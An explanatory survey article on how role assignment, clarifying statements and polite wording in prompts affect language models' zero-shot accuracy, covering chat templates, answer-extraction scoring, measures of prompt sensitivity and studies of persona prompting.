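# How role assignment, clarification and polite framing in prompts affect the zero-shot performance of language models

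## What do zero-shot, role assignment, clarification and polite framing mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. People direct it by writing a *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. A model can answer the same request differently when only the wording changes. People are often advised to tell the model it is an expert, spell out what they mean and say please. Researchers test such advice by keeping the task the same, varying the words around it and counting the right answers.

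An example question is "Which of these countries is the largest?", with the options A. India, B. Russia, C. Canada and D. Brazil. The correct answer is B. The table below shows five ways to ask a model this question. In every row, the question and its options follow the words shown.

| Prompt variant | Words before the question |
|---|---|
| Bare | Answer this question. |
| With a role | You are a geographer. Answer this question. |
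| With a clarifying statement | Answer this question. "Largest" means largest by area. Reply with one letter. |
| With "please" | Please answer this question. |
| With all three | You are a geographer. Please answer this question. "Largest" means largest by area. Reply with one letter. |

Each row is a *prompt variant*, one of several wordings of the same task. "You are a geographer" is a *role assignment*, a sentence that tells the model who it is; many papers call this persona prompting. A *clarifying statement* explains what the task, its labels or the wanted output mean. The one in the table specifies both the sense of "largest" and the form of the reply. "Please" is a *politeness marker*, which changes the social tone of the request but not its content. The last row contains more than one addition, so if it scored higher than the bare row, we couldn't tell which addition had helped.

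All five variants are *zero-shot*, which means the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt first shows the model several other questions with their answers. Lambert (2025) describes the shift from few-shot to zero-shot prompts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Early models worked as a kind of autocomplete, so testers gave them examples of the pattern to continue. After instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, a plain request was usually enough. Zero-shot testing is now the usual practice for models tuned this way, according to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026).

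### How a chat prompt reaches the model

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled system, user or assistant. The *system message* comes first. The product's developer usually writes it, and the person chatting usually doesn't see it. The user's request comes next, and the model's replies are labeled assistant.

The model takes in one long sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A short piece of code called the chat template converts the messages into this sequence. According to Lambert, the template takes each message in order and writes an opening marker, the label, the text and a closing marker. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the natural continuation is a reply. The markers are reserved tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse.

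So a system message is just text near the start of the sequence. Models give it priority because they are trained to. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* tells developers that instructions given at a higher level take priority over the user's prompt. The company's models have several such levels. OpenAI (2024) renamed the old "system" level "developer" and added a "platform" level for its own messages.

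Because of the template, a prompt written without a role assignment may still contain one. The appendix of *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates for two model families. The LLaDA-8B template only wraps the user's message, while the Dream-7B template also inserts a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant." (Both models fill in masked text instead of writing strictly left to right, but the wrapping works the same way.) On Dream, the first row of the table therefore already contains a role assignment, and adding the geographer to the user's message gives the model two. The markers also differ between families, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the exact ones for every model it tests.

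Given the whole sequence, an ordinary chat model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the tester chooses. Suppose the model could only answer with one of the four option letters, and their numbers were 1 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C and D. At a temperature of 1, B gets a probability of about 81% and A about 11%. B falls to 55% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 98% at 0.5. Temperature zero is shorthand for always taking the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. In both cases, the program appends the token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker.

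Every token in the prompt affects the numbers $z_i$, so adding "please" nearly always changes the probabilities a little, but it may not change the answer. In the example, B leads A by two points, so at temperature zero the model would still answer B after a shift of half a point towards A. The same shift would change the answer if the two options were almost level.

### Two meanings of "role"

The word "role" causes some confusion in this literature because it can mean either the label on a message, such as "system" or "user", or the character that a sentence in the prompt gives to the model. The two are independent, since "You are a geographer" can appear in the system message or the user message, and a system message need not mention a character.

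Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, studied the "system" and "user" roles that label messages in a prompt. One of their zero-shot set-ups puts the whole prompt in the user message. The other moves the instruction, such as classifying a film plot as comedy, action, drama or horror, into the system message and leaves only the plot in the user message. Neither set-up tells the model that it is a film critic, so the comparison is not evidence about personas, although the paper's title could suggest that it is.

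The boundary of role assignment is also unclear. An example in OpenAI's current documentation instructs GPT-6.2 Astra to "Talk like a pirate", which sets a manner of speech without quite stating an identity.

### How replies become a score

To score a prompt variant, a tester needs a set of questions with known answers. One pass through the whole set with one variant is a *run*. *Accuracy* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so 412 right out of 500 gives 82.4%. A repeated run should give nearly the same result at temperature zero, but it may not at higher temperatures, where part of any gap between two variants can be luck. Rouzegar and Makrehchi used temperature zero. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer usually run at a higher temperature.

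Deciding what the model answered is harder. In one method, the tester skips the written reply and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of being the next token. This takes little compute and involves no sampling, but Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, point out that it ignores how large the probabilities are. If the model would most likely have continued with "The" or "Russia", the four letters share very little probability, and picking the largest is close to picking at random. The method also works poorly for models that need to reason before answering, because it gives them no chance to do so.

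The alternative is to let the model write and then have a program find the answer in the text using an *answer extraction* rule. The examples below apply two such rules to five invented replies, each of which correctly answers a different question. The strict rule requires the words "The answer is" followed by a letter. The loose rule takes the last capital A, B, C or D that stands alone.

| Reply | Key | Strict rule reads | Loose rule reads |
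|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is B. | B | B | B |
| Answer: A | A | nothing | A |
| I would go with D here. | D | nothing | D |
| Russia. | B | nothing | nothing |
| The answer is C. Many people pick A. | C | C | A |

A human marker would give this model 100%. The strict rule gives it 40%. The loose rule gives it 60%, but misgrades one reply that the strict rule graded correctly.

The same problem occurs in real tests. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The model got 15.3% under a strict rule for reading its answers and 68.4% under one that accepted more phrasings. It got 77.0% when it was given its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and scored on what came next. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports a similar effect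 on hard mathematics problems from its popular public leaderboard, in a test that used worked examples. A better program for extracting answers raised the average score of 3,751 models by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they tend to put answers in a box notation that the old program could not extract.

The program can also make errors after extraction, when it compares the extracted answer with the key and treats "2.00" and "2$" as different answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the errors from the two stages. Their pattern-matching score for Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions was 23.8 points below the true score, and only half a point of that came from replies the program could not parse. Some testers now use a second model to read the replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first tries text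 patterns and then asks GPT-4o-mini which letter the reply gives. Using a second model seems to be an improvement. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching ranked two models on a general-knowledge test in the opposite order from human markers, while a model acting as judge agreed with the humans.

This matters when comparing prompt variants because wording affects the form of a reply as well as its content. Adding "End with the words 'The answer is' and the letter" to the five questions above could raise the strict score from 40% to 100% without improving the model's knowledge. Rouzegar and Makrehchi guarded against this by measuring correctness and format separately. On one set of common-sense questions, moving the instruction to the system message raised the share of GPT-3.5's replies in the requested form from 24% to 60%, while the correctness score stayed at 68. Strict scoring alone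 would have made this look like a large gain in common sense.

### Wording that informs and wording that does not

The additions in the first table differ in how much information they give the model about the task. The bare question has two defensible answers, since the largest country by population is India, and "largest by area" rules that answer out. "Reply with one letter" specifies only the form of the reply, and "please" specifies nothing about the answer or its form. A fair test for whether an addition carries information is to ask if it would give a careful person who had read the bare version a reason to change the answer or its form.

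Whether a role assignment is informative depends on the role and on the question. "You are a geographer" weakly suggests area, while "You are a demographer" suggests population, and so the wrong option. Neither role would have given the model any information about what was being asked if the question had been which metal has the symbol Na.

Pecher and colleagues compared prompts that differ in how much information they give about the task. Their minimal prompts for classifying texts contain little more than the text, such as a film review, without stating that the task is to judge its sentiment or that the permitted labels are "positive" and "negative". A model may reasonably respond by continuing the review. Their instruction prompts state the task and the labels. Multiple-choice questions fall in between because the options show the possible answers even without an instruction. Pecher and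 colleagues conclude that a significant part of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier work came from prompts that left out this information.

If accuracy rises after an informative addition to the prompt, the obvious explanation is that the task became clearer, and a human might well have improved too. Adding "please" doesn't make the task clearer, so a rise after it needs another explanation, such as chance, the rule used to extract answers, or something the model learned in training.

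### Where the choice of words counts

Every published benchmark score comes from a particular prompt wording. Lambert warns that AI companies do not fully disclose the prompts and settings behind the scores they announce, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

In products, the system message applies to every conversation. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to make replies less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company's tests had been too narrow to catch a 3% drop in quality. OpenAI advises developers to keep using one exact model version and to build tests of their prompts.

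Researchers also use models in place of people to label data or take part in experiments. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, repeated two language experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the participant. The zero-shot prompt described the person the model was to imitate, including that person's mother tongue. This role assignment clearly gives the model relevant information, because the experiments test how speakers of a given language judge words. Ferrazzo's procedure lets the researcher try different wordings on one simulated participant until the output is as expected. The researcher then runs the best-performing prompt once for each person in the original study. Some of the agreement with human participants may therefore come from the search for a good wording.

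## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Suppose adding "please" to a prompt raises a model's accuracy by two points. That gain is little evidence that politeness helps if changing "Answer this question" to "Answer the question below" also moves accuracy by two points. Testers therefore need a *paraphrase control*, a set of rewordings that should have no effect, to measure how far scores move anyway.

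### How to measure the movement

The scores in this table are invented. Three models answer the same 100 questions under four wordings of one instruction.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 70 |
| 2 | 82 | 74 | 71 |
| 3 | 76 | 79 | 69 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 74 |
| Mean | 80 | 76 | 71 |
| Maximum | 82 | 79 | 74 |
| Minimum | 76 | 73 | 69 |
| Spread | 6 | 6 | 5 |

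Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question $j$ correctly under wording $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $J$ questions and $I$ wordings, the score for one wording, the mean and the *spread* are

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}, \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i S_i, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_i S_i - \min_i S_i .$$

The spread between the highest and lowest scores is easy to understand, but it depends on how many wordings the tester tried. Trying another wording can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a spread over 200 wordings isn't comparable with a spread over five. Luck also affects the highest and lowest scores, so random changes in the answers to borderline questions make the spread larger.

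Wording can also change which model looks best. Wordings 1 and 2 rank the models A, B, C. Wording 3 puts B first, and wording 4 puts B last. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings of $K$ models, where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Wordings 1 and 3 give 0.5, wordings 3 and 4 give −0.5, and the average over all six pairs is 0.42. Kendall's $W$ summarizes all the rankings at once, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). If $R_k$ is the sum of model $k$'s ranks over $m$ wordings, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums, then

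$$W = \frac{12\sum_k (R_k-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(K^3-K)} .$$

The rank sums in the table are 5, 8 and 11, so $W$ is 0.56.

None of these numbers shows what happens to individual answers. Model A scores 82 under wordings 2 and 4, but it may be getting different questions right. A question that it gets right under one wording and wrong under the other is a *discordant question*. Errica and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for classification tasks that work at this level. *Sensitivity* is how much the model's label for one input varies across rewordings, and a tester can compute it without knowing the correct labels. *Consistency* is how similarly the model treats two inputs that belong to the same class. Let $p_x(y)$ be the share of wordings under which the model gives input $x$ the label $y$, out of $L$ possible labels. Then

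$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_y p_x(y)\log p_x(y), \qquad \text{consistency}(x,x') = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_x(y)-p_{x'}(y)| .$$

For example, a model might label one favorable film review "positive" under three prompt wordings and "negative" under a fourth, and label a second favorable review "positive" under all four. The first review would have a sensitivity of 0.81 and the second a sensitivity of 0, and the consistency of the pair would be 0.75. A model that gives the same wrong label every time also has a sensitivity of 0, so sensitivity is only useful alongside accuracy.

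### Estimating many scores from few answers

Testing 100 wordings on 100 questions takes 10,000 answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a five-step method that can work from 200 answers.

1. Choose which combinations of wording and question to try. The program repeatedly takes a wording with the fewest trials so far and pairs it with a question that has the fewest. With 200 trials, each wording gets two questions and each question comes up about twice.
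2. Run the model on those combinations and mark the answers.
3. Fit a statistical model to the marks. It gives each wording a quality $\theta_i$ and each question a difficulty $\beta_j$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to
$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}} .$$
4. Estimate each wording's score by using the real marks where they exist and the predicted probabilities everywhere else.
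5. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off whichever part of the distribution matters.

The formula in step 3 is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. If a wording has a quality of 1.5 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 73%. Two marks by themselves are far too few to judge a wording, so the better versions of PromptEval compute $\theta_i$ from features that wordings share. These features can be the number of line breaks and colons, or a list of numbers that another language model uses to represent the text. Evidence about one wording then informs the estimates for similar ones.

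Polo and colleagues suggest using a model's median score across prompts as its typical performance. They treat the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user who knows nothing about prompts might get.

They checked the method against complete results from three benchmarks. Two hundred answers, roughly 1% of the full set, were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the extremes took more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they could estimate the distribution over 100 wordings with the compute of two ordinary runs.

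PromptEval's formula has no term for how well a particular wording suits a particular question, so the method can estimate how scores are distributed but is poor at finding discordant questions. Its estimates apply only to the wordings the tester supplies, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

### The early findings

Much of the alarm about prompt wording goes back to a study of formatting by Sclar and colleagues (2023), which kept the content of prompts the same and varied details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. According to Polo and colleagues, the gap between two formats reached 76 accuracy points on some tasks. That was the most extreme result, and it came from openly available models given prompts with worked examples. A format's performance with one model also only weakly predicted its performance with another.

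In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks, which gave an average of just over 200 rewordings per task, and a member of the team removed the incorrect ones. They then tested up to 16 models on 100 examples per wording. Average accuracy differed significantly between wordings on 21 of the 25 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

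Model rankings changed as well. On one task, a model called T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. Kendall's $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the answer format. (Those tasks also used only the 11 largest models, so the comparison isn't clean.)

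Some of that study's more striking results come from searching for extremes. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. But 240 wordings make 28,680 pairs, and with only 100 examples per wording, a few pairs could produce very different rankings by chance. The values of $W$ are better evidence because they use every wording.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) summarizes another early study, in which Salinas and Morstatter (2024) made small changes to prompts for 11 classification tasks. Adding extra whitespace or a polite phrase could alter the model's predictions and its overall accuracy.

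Scores varied less with format when they were averaged over many questions. Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 formats each. Within a single subject, the spread was around 10 points for most models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, it was much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every format. A subject has about 250 questions on average, while the whole test has about 14,000, so gains on some questions are more likely to offset losses on others.

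### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Some of this movement may come from strict scoring rules, which can miss correct replies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rules account for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings per benchmark. They scored the results both by each benchmark's conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options, and by having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare the tested model's written reply with the correct answer.

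The difference was very large in some cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, depending on the wording. The standard deviation over the 12 wordings was 28 points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and it seems very unlikely that a polite rewording removed Gemma-2's knowledge of school science.

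Rankings also became steadier, though less uniformly. The fairest comparison uses the four open models that Hua and colleagues scored both ways. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' ranking still changes a lot. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for that benchmark includes three commercial models. Adding them probably raises the correlation because models further apart in ability are easier to rank.

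Bad scoring rules cause the problem, and a carefully written scoring program can do well. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional scoring program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, the rank correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark replies to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. They take the results as further support, since the marks mostly agreed across wordings. But some of the changes were real, because even with human markers, the mark changed with the wording for 27% of questions across all six benchmarks and for 48% on GPQA Diamond. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 50 questions in the human sample changed between right and wrong, but the gains and losses canceled out, so its average hardly moved.

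So the scoring argument is convincing for the large swings in average scores, but much less so for individual answers. It also fits Pecher and colleagues' findings on minimal prompts, since a model is more likely to reply in an unexpected form when the prompt doesn't list the permitted labels.

A model used as a judge is also somewhat sensitive to wording. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the instructions for judging replies from four models, and the ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the versions. But that judge had to decide which of two open-ended replies was better, while the judge in the study by Hua and colleagues only had to compare a reply with a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores barely changed.

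The wording of the answer options also affects scores when a tester scores by probability. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. The two models should know much the same facts, but the first scored 72.3% on the easier ARC questions and the second 70.0%. The researchers' method, ParaEval, scores each option under up to six phrasings and keeps the highest probability. It reduced the gap to 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it turned the first model's 4.4-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit.

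They also reworded only the correct options, again keeping the most probable phrasing, and accuracy rose by 8 points or more. Part of that rise comes from the method itself, because giving one option several chances can only help it. Treating every option the same way gives a more informative comparison. Most of these tests used prompts with five worked examples, so they provide evidence about how to phrase the options but little about how to phrase an instruction.

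### What recent tests show

Rewording a factual question appears to affect recent models less than it affected those of 2023. Typos still easily disrupt recent models, and on open-ended tasks a new wording can change the results a lot. The comparison over time is rough because these studies didn't run the same wordings on old and new models.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested commercial and open models without worked examples. The alterations included paraphrases written by GPT-4o, word-level changes such as typos, extra spaces and missing small words, and padding around the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks. People and a judge model checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to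 answer. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrase | Word-level changes | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

For most of these models, paraphrasing lowered scores by less than a point. The paraphrasing column is the most relevant to roles and politeness, since adding "please" is closer to a paraphrase than to a typo. A one-point gain from a role assignment on a multiple-choice test is therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary rewording, and for GPT-5 the same is true of a five-point gain.

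Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may make questions easier by putting them into standard language. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may make it look less steady than it is in normal use. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose overall, but its average loss under the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Model size helps against some alterations but hardly against others. Padding lowered the large Llama model's score far less than the small one's, but word-level changes lowered it only two points less. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

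Romanou and colleagues report a further result that is easy to misread, which is that alterations account for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They split the total variance into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others, and a part that comes from the same question changing between right and wrong. If $p_j$ is the share of prompt versions under which a model gets question $j$ right, and $\bar{p}$ is its overall accuracy, the second part as a share of the whole is

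$$\frac{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} .$$

A strong model on an easy test can look very brittle by this measure, even if few of its results change. For example, a model that always answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other four right half the time has a share of 51%. Each prompt also had only one run, so any random variation between runs counts towards the share.

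A medical study reaches a more worrying conclusion, but on weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on about 100 reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% after changes to sentence structure. Those figures closely match the study's response rate, defined as the share of valid responses, so the models may not have given fewer correct answers. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

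Rewording can raise scores too. A study in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) covers 120 tasks and sorts rewordings by the kind of linguistic change they make. Reformulated instructions produced average gains of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.3% in summarizing and 6.0% in completing text. Those rewordings were meant to improve the prompt, so an arbitrary paraphrase would probably give smaller gains.

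*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of rewording that caused no reliable shift in scores. Its questions describe small emergencies, such as rain falling on both a dog in a waterproof coat and a watercolor painting, and ask which to deal with first. A separate model rewrote the questions, and two judge models accepted 262 of the 285 rewrites. Four current models then answered each accepted version four times. The rate at which they put the person or animal first differed by 1 to 6 points between the original and reworded questions, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

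The result suggests at most a small shift for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate fell by 3 points (interval −6.3 to +0.3). The interval for Jev 1.13, −22 to +10, is compatible with a large shift. Each question had its own rewrite, so the test would miss changes on individual questions that canceled out. It also measured choices rather than accuracy.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) found much larger shifts on a creative task. They asked ten models to describe a creature from an alien planet, and a panel of judge models counted how many of ten features differed from those of Earth animals. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.1 to 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording, so some of this variation is due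 to chance.

One rewording raised the score of every model. It asked for "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" instead of "a creature that lives on an alien planet". An organism can be a plant or a microbe, and a careful human writer might also have taken the new wording as permission to imagine something stranger. Even a paraphrase meant as a neutral control can carry information about the task.

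## Does telling a model who it is make it more accurate?

On questions with a known right answer, assigning a role usually changes accuracy very little. In the broadest tests, no role reliably beat having no role, and several lowered accuracy. The main contrary evidence is a 2026 test of 20 models, which reports gains of up to 44 points, but most of those gains seem to come from how the study selected and scored its results.

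### The early case for roles

"Act as a..." became common advice soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 as an example. Also in 2023, Kong and co-authors found that role-play improved zero-shot reasoning. They matched the role to the task, so for coin-flip problems they told the model to play a coin. That same year, Xu and co-authors used expert roles to improve performance. A fitting role was meant to steer the model towards the answers such an expert would give.

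Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance on a task. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which ones. Some had no control without a role, so they could compare roles but not show that any role helped. One used a stronger model to process the role-playing models' replies, which could raise the score by itself.

### 162 roles and no winner

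Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran the comparison that the early papers lacked. They collected more than 300 roles and removed the rare ones, which left 112 occupations and 50 interpersonal roles such as mother, friend and boss. They tested nine open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 26 subjects in fields from law to mathematics.

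Each role appeared in two kinds of prompt. The speaker prompt told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer"), and the audience prompt told it who it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). Both also had a variant that began with "Imagine". The control prompt contained only the question.

Some models are simply better than others, so the researchers used a mixed-effects regression, which separates a model's general ability from the effect of the role. In its basic form,

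$$A_{rm} = \alpha + \beta_r + u_m + \varepsilon_{rm},$$

where $A_{rm}$ is the accuracy of model $m$ with role $r$, $\alpha$ is the average accuracy without a role, $u_m$ is how far model $m$ sits above or below that average, and $\varepsilon_{rm}$ is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is $\beta_r$, the average change that comes with role $r$.

No role had a $\beta_r$ significantly above zero. Even if all 162 roles had no effect, about four on average would look significantly better by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so it's striking that none did. Some roles lowered accuracy in particular models, as "ecologist" did for Mistral-7B. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama-3-70B than in the smaller models, while none of the 162 significantly changed accuracy in the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

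Roles from the question's own field were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than roles from other fields, or about one question in 250. This compares, for example, lawyers with doctors on law questions, so it doesn't show that the lawyer role did better than no role. The audience wording also did slightly better than the speaker wording. That counts somewhat against the theory that roles work by giving the model expertise, since "You are talking to a lawyer" doesn't make the model a lawyer.

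Zheng and colleagues tried to pick a role for each question, since a role that doesn't help on average could still help on some questions. One method chose the role whose prompt was most similar to the question. Another used a small trained model to identify the question's subject, with 78% accuracy, and then chose the best role from that field. A third trained a small model to predict the successful roles directly. Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and on the largest Qwen model they did worse.

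Yet accuracy rose a great deal when the researchers used the answer key to pick the best role for each question. They conclude that some role can lead to the right answer on a given question, but that nobody can predict which. Chance is a simpler explanation for much of that rise. A model that guessed at random among four options, once under each of 162 roles, would get a question right at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^{162}$, which is almost exactly 1. Picking the best role with the answer key would then give a score of almost 100% to a model that knew nothing. Real answers under different roles agree far more than random guesses do, so chance raises the score less in practice. Still, if the differences between roles were mostly chance, we would expect attempts to predict the best role to fail, as they did.

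People still cite an earlier version of the study, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, as evidence that roles such as "friend" work better than "helpful assistant". Even if they do, using no role might work just as well, and the later version tests this.

### Roles against paraphrases of one role

Changing the role also changes the wording, which can change scores on its own. To separate the two effects, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 roles with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" and with no role. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, such as "supportive aide" and "proficient sidekick". The list of roles differs from that of Zheng and colleagues and includes religions, ideologies, illnesses and political figures as well as jobs. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered each question once at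 temperature zero.

Scores varied more across the 162 roles than across the 30 paraphrases, for every model and every set of questions. The larger number of roles explains part of this, since 162 random draws would have a spread about 30% wider than 30 draws if both sets varied equally. But the difference was sometimes much larger than that. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's scores for its best and worst roles were 38.56 points apart, while its scores for the paraphrases mostly stayed close to its score without a role.

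So roles can affect accuracy beyond the effect of rewording. But the lowest-scoring role in that comparison was "person with fascism ideology", and a model that gives false answers in that role may be following the prompt correctly, since the role implies which beliefs to express. The gap between GPT-4's best and worst roles was much smaller, at 4.58 points.

For expert roles, the study ranked all 193 conditions by average accuracy across the models. Having no role came first overall and in three of MMLU's four broad fields. Experts did better on the narrow subjects that matched their jobs, as these ranks show.

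| Subject | No role | Average expert | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

Psychology had only one expert role, so its average and best are the same. For the other three subjects, a user would have had to know in advance which expert to pick to get the best result. "Lawyer" and "person in law industry" sound interchangeable. None of the eleven health roles beat the plain question. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and a few tenths of a point could separate fifth place from twenty-second.

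### What should a role do?

Most researchers in this area have studied which roles change a model's score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues considered which changes a user should want, and set three requirements. A model given an expert role should do at least as well as one given no role. An irrelevant detail in the role, such as a name, should make no difference. A relevant detail should change performance in the direction it implies, so that a model told it is a graduate does better than one told it never went to school.

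The first two requirements use the same gap. If $M(p,T)$ is the model's score on task $T$ with role $p$, and $M(\varnothing,T)$ is its score without a role, then

$$\text{Adv}(p,T) = M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T).$$

For an expert this should be zero or more. For irrelevant details, the researchers took the lowest gap in a group $I$, such as twelve first names,

$$\text{Rob}(I,T) = \min_{p \in I}\,\text{Adv}(p,T),$$

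and it should be zero. For the third requirement they used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share in the wrong order. If people with primary, secondary and college education score 60, 64 and 62, two of the three pairs are in order and $\tau$ is 0.33.

The evaluation covered nine open models and 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert roles either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. No significant difference was a common result. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with a moderately specialized expert, which improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With narrowly specialized experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

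Expert roles produced a significant average gain only when a second model read each question and named an expert for it, such as an expert in Minoan civilization or in "properties of the ceiling function". A fixed role, such as "expert in biology" for every biology question, did not. The question-specific roles may work as hints about the topic, but the study did not test the same hint without the role ("This question is about the ceiling function").

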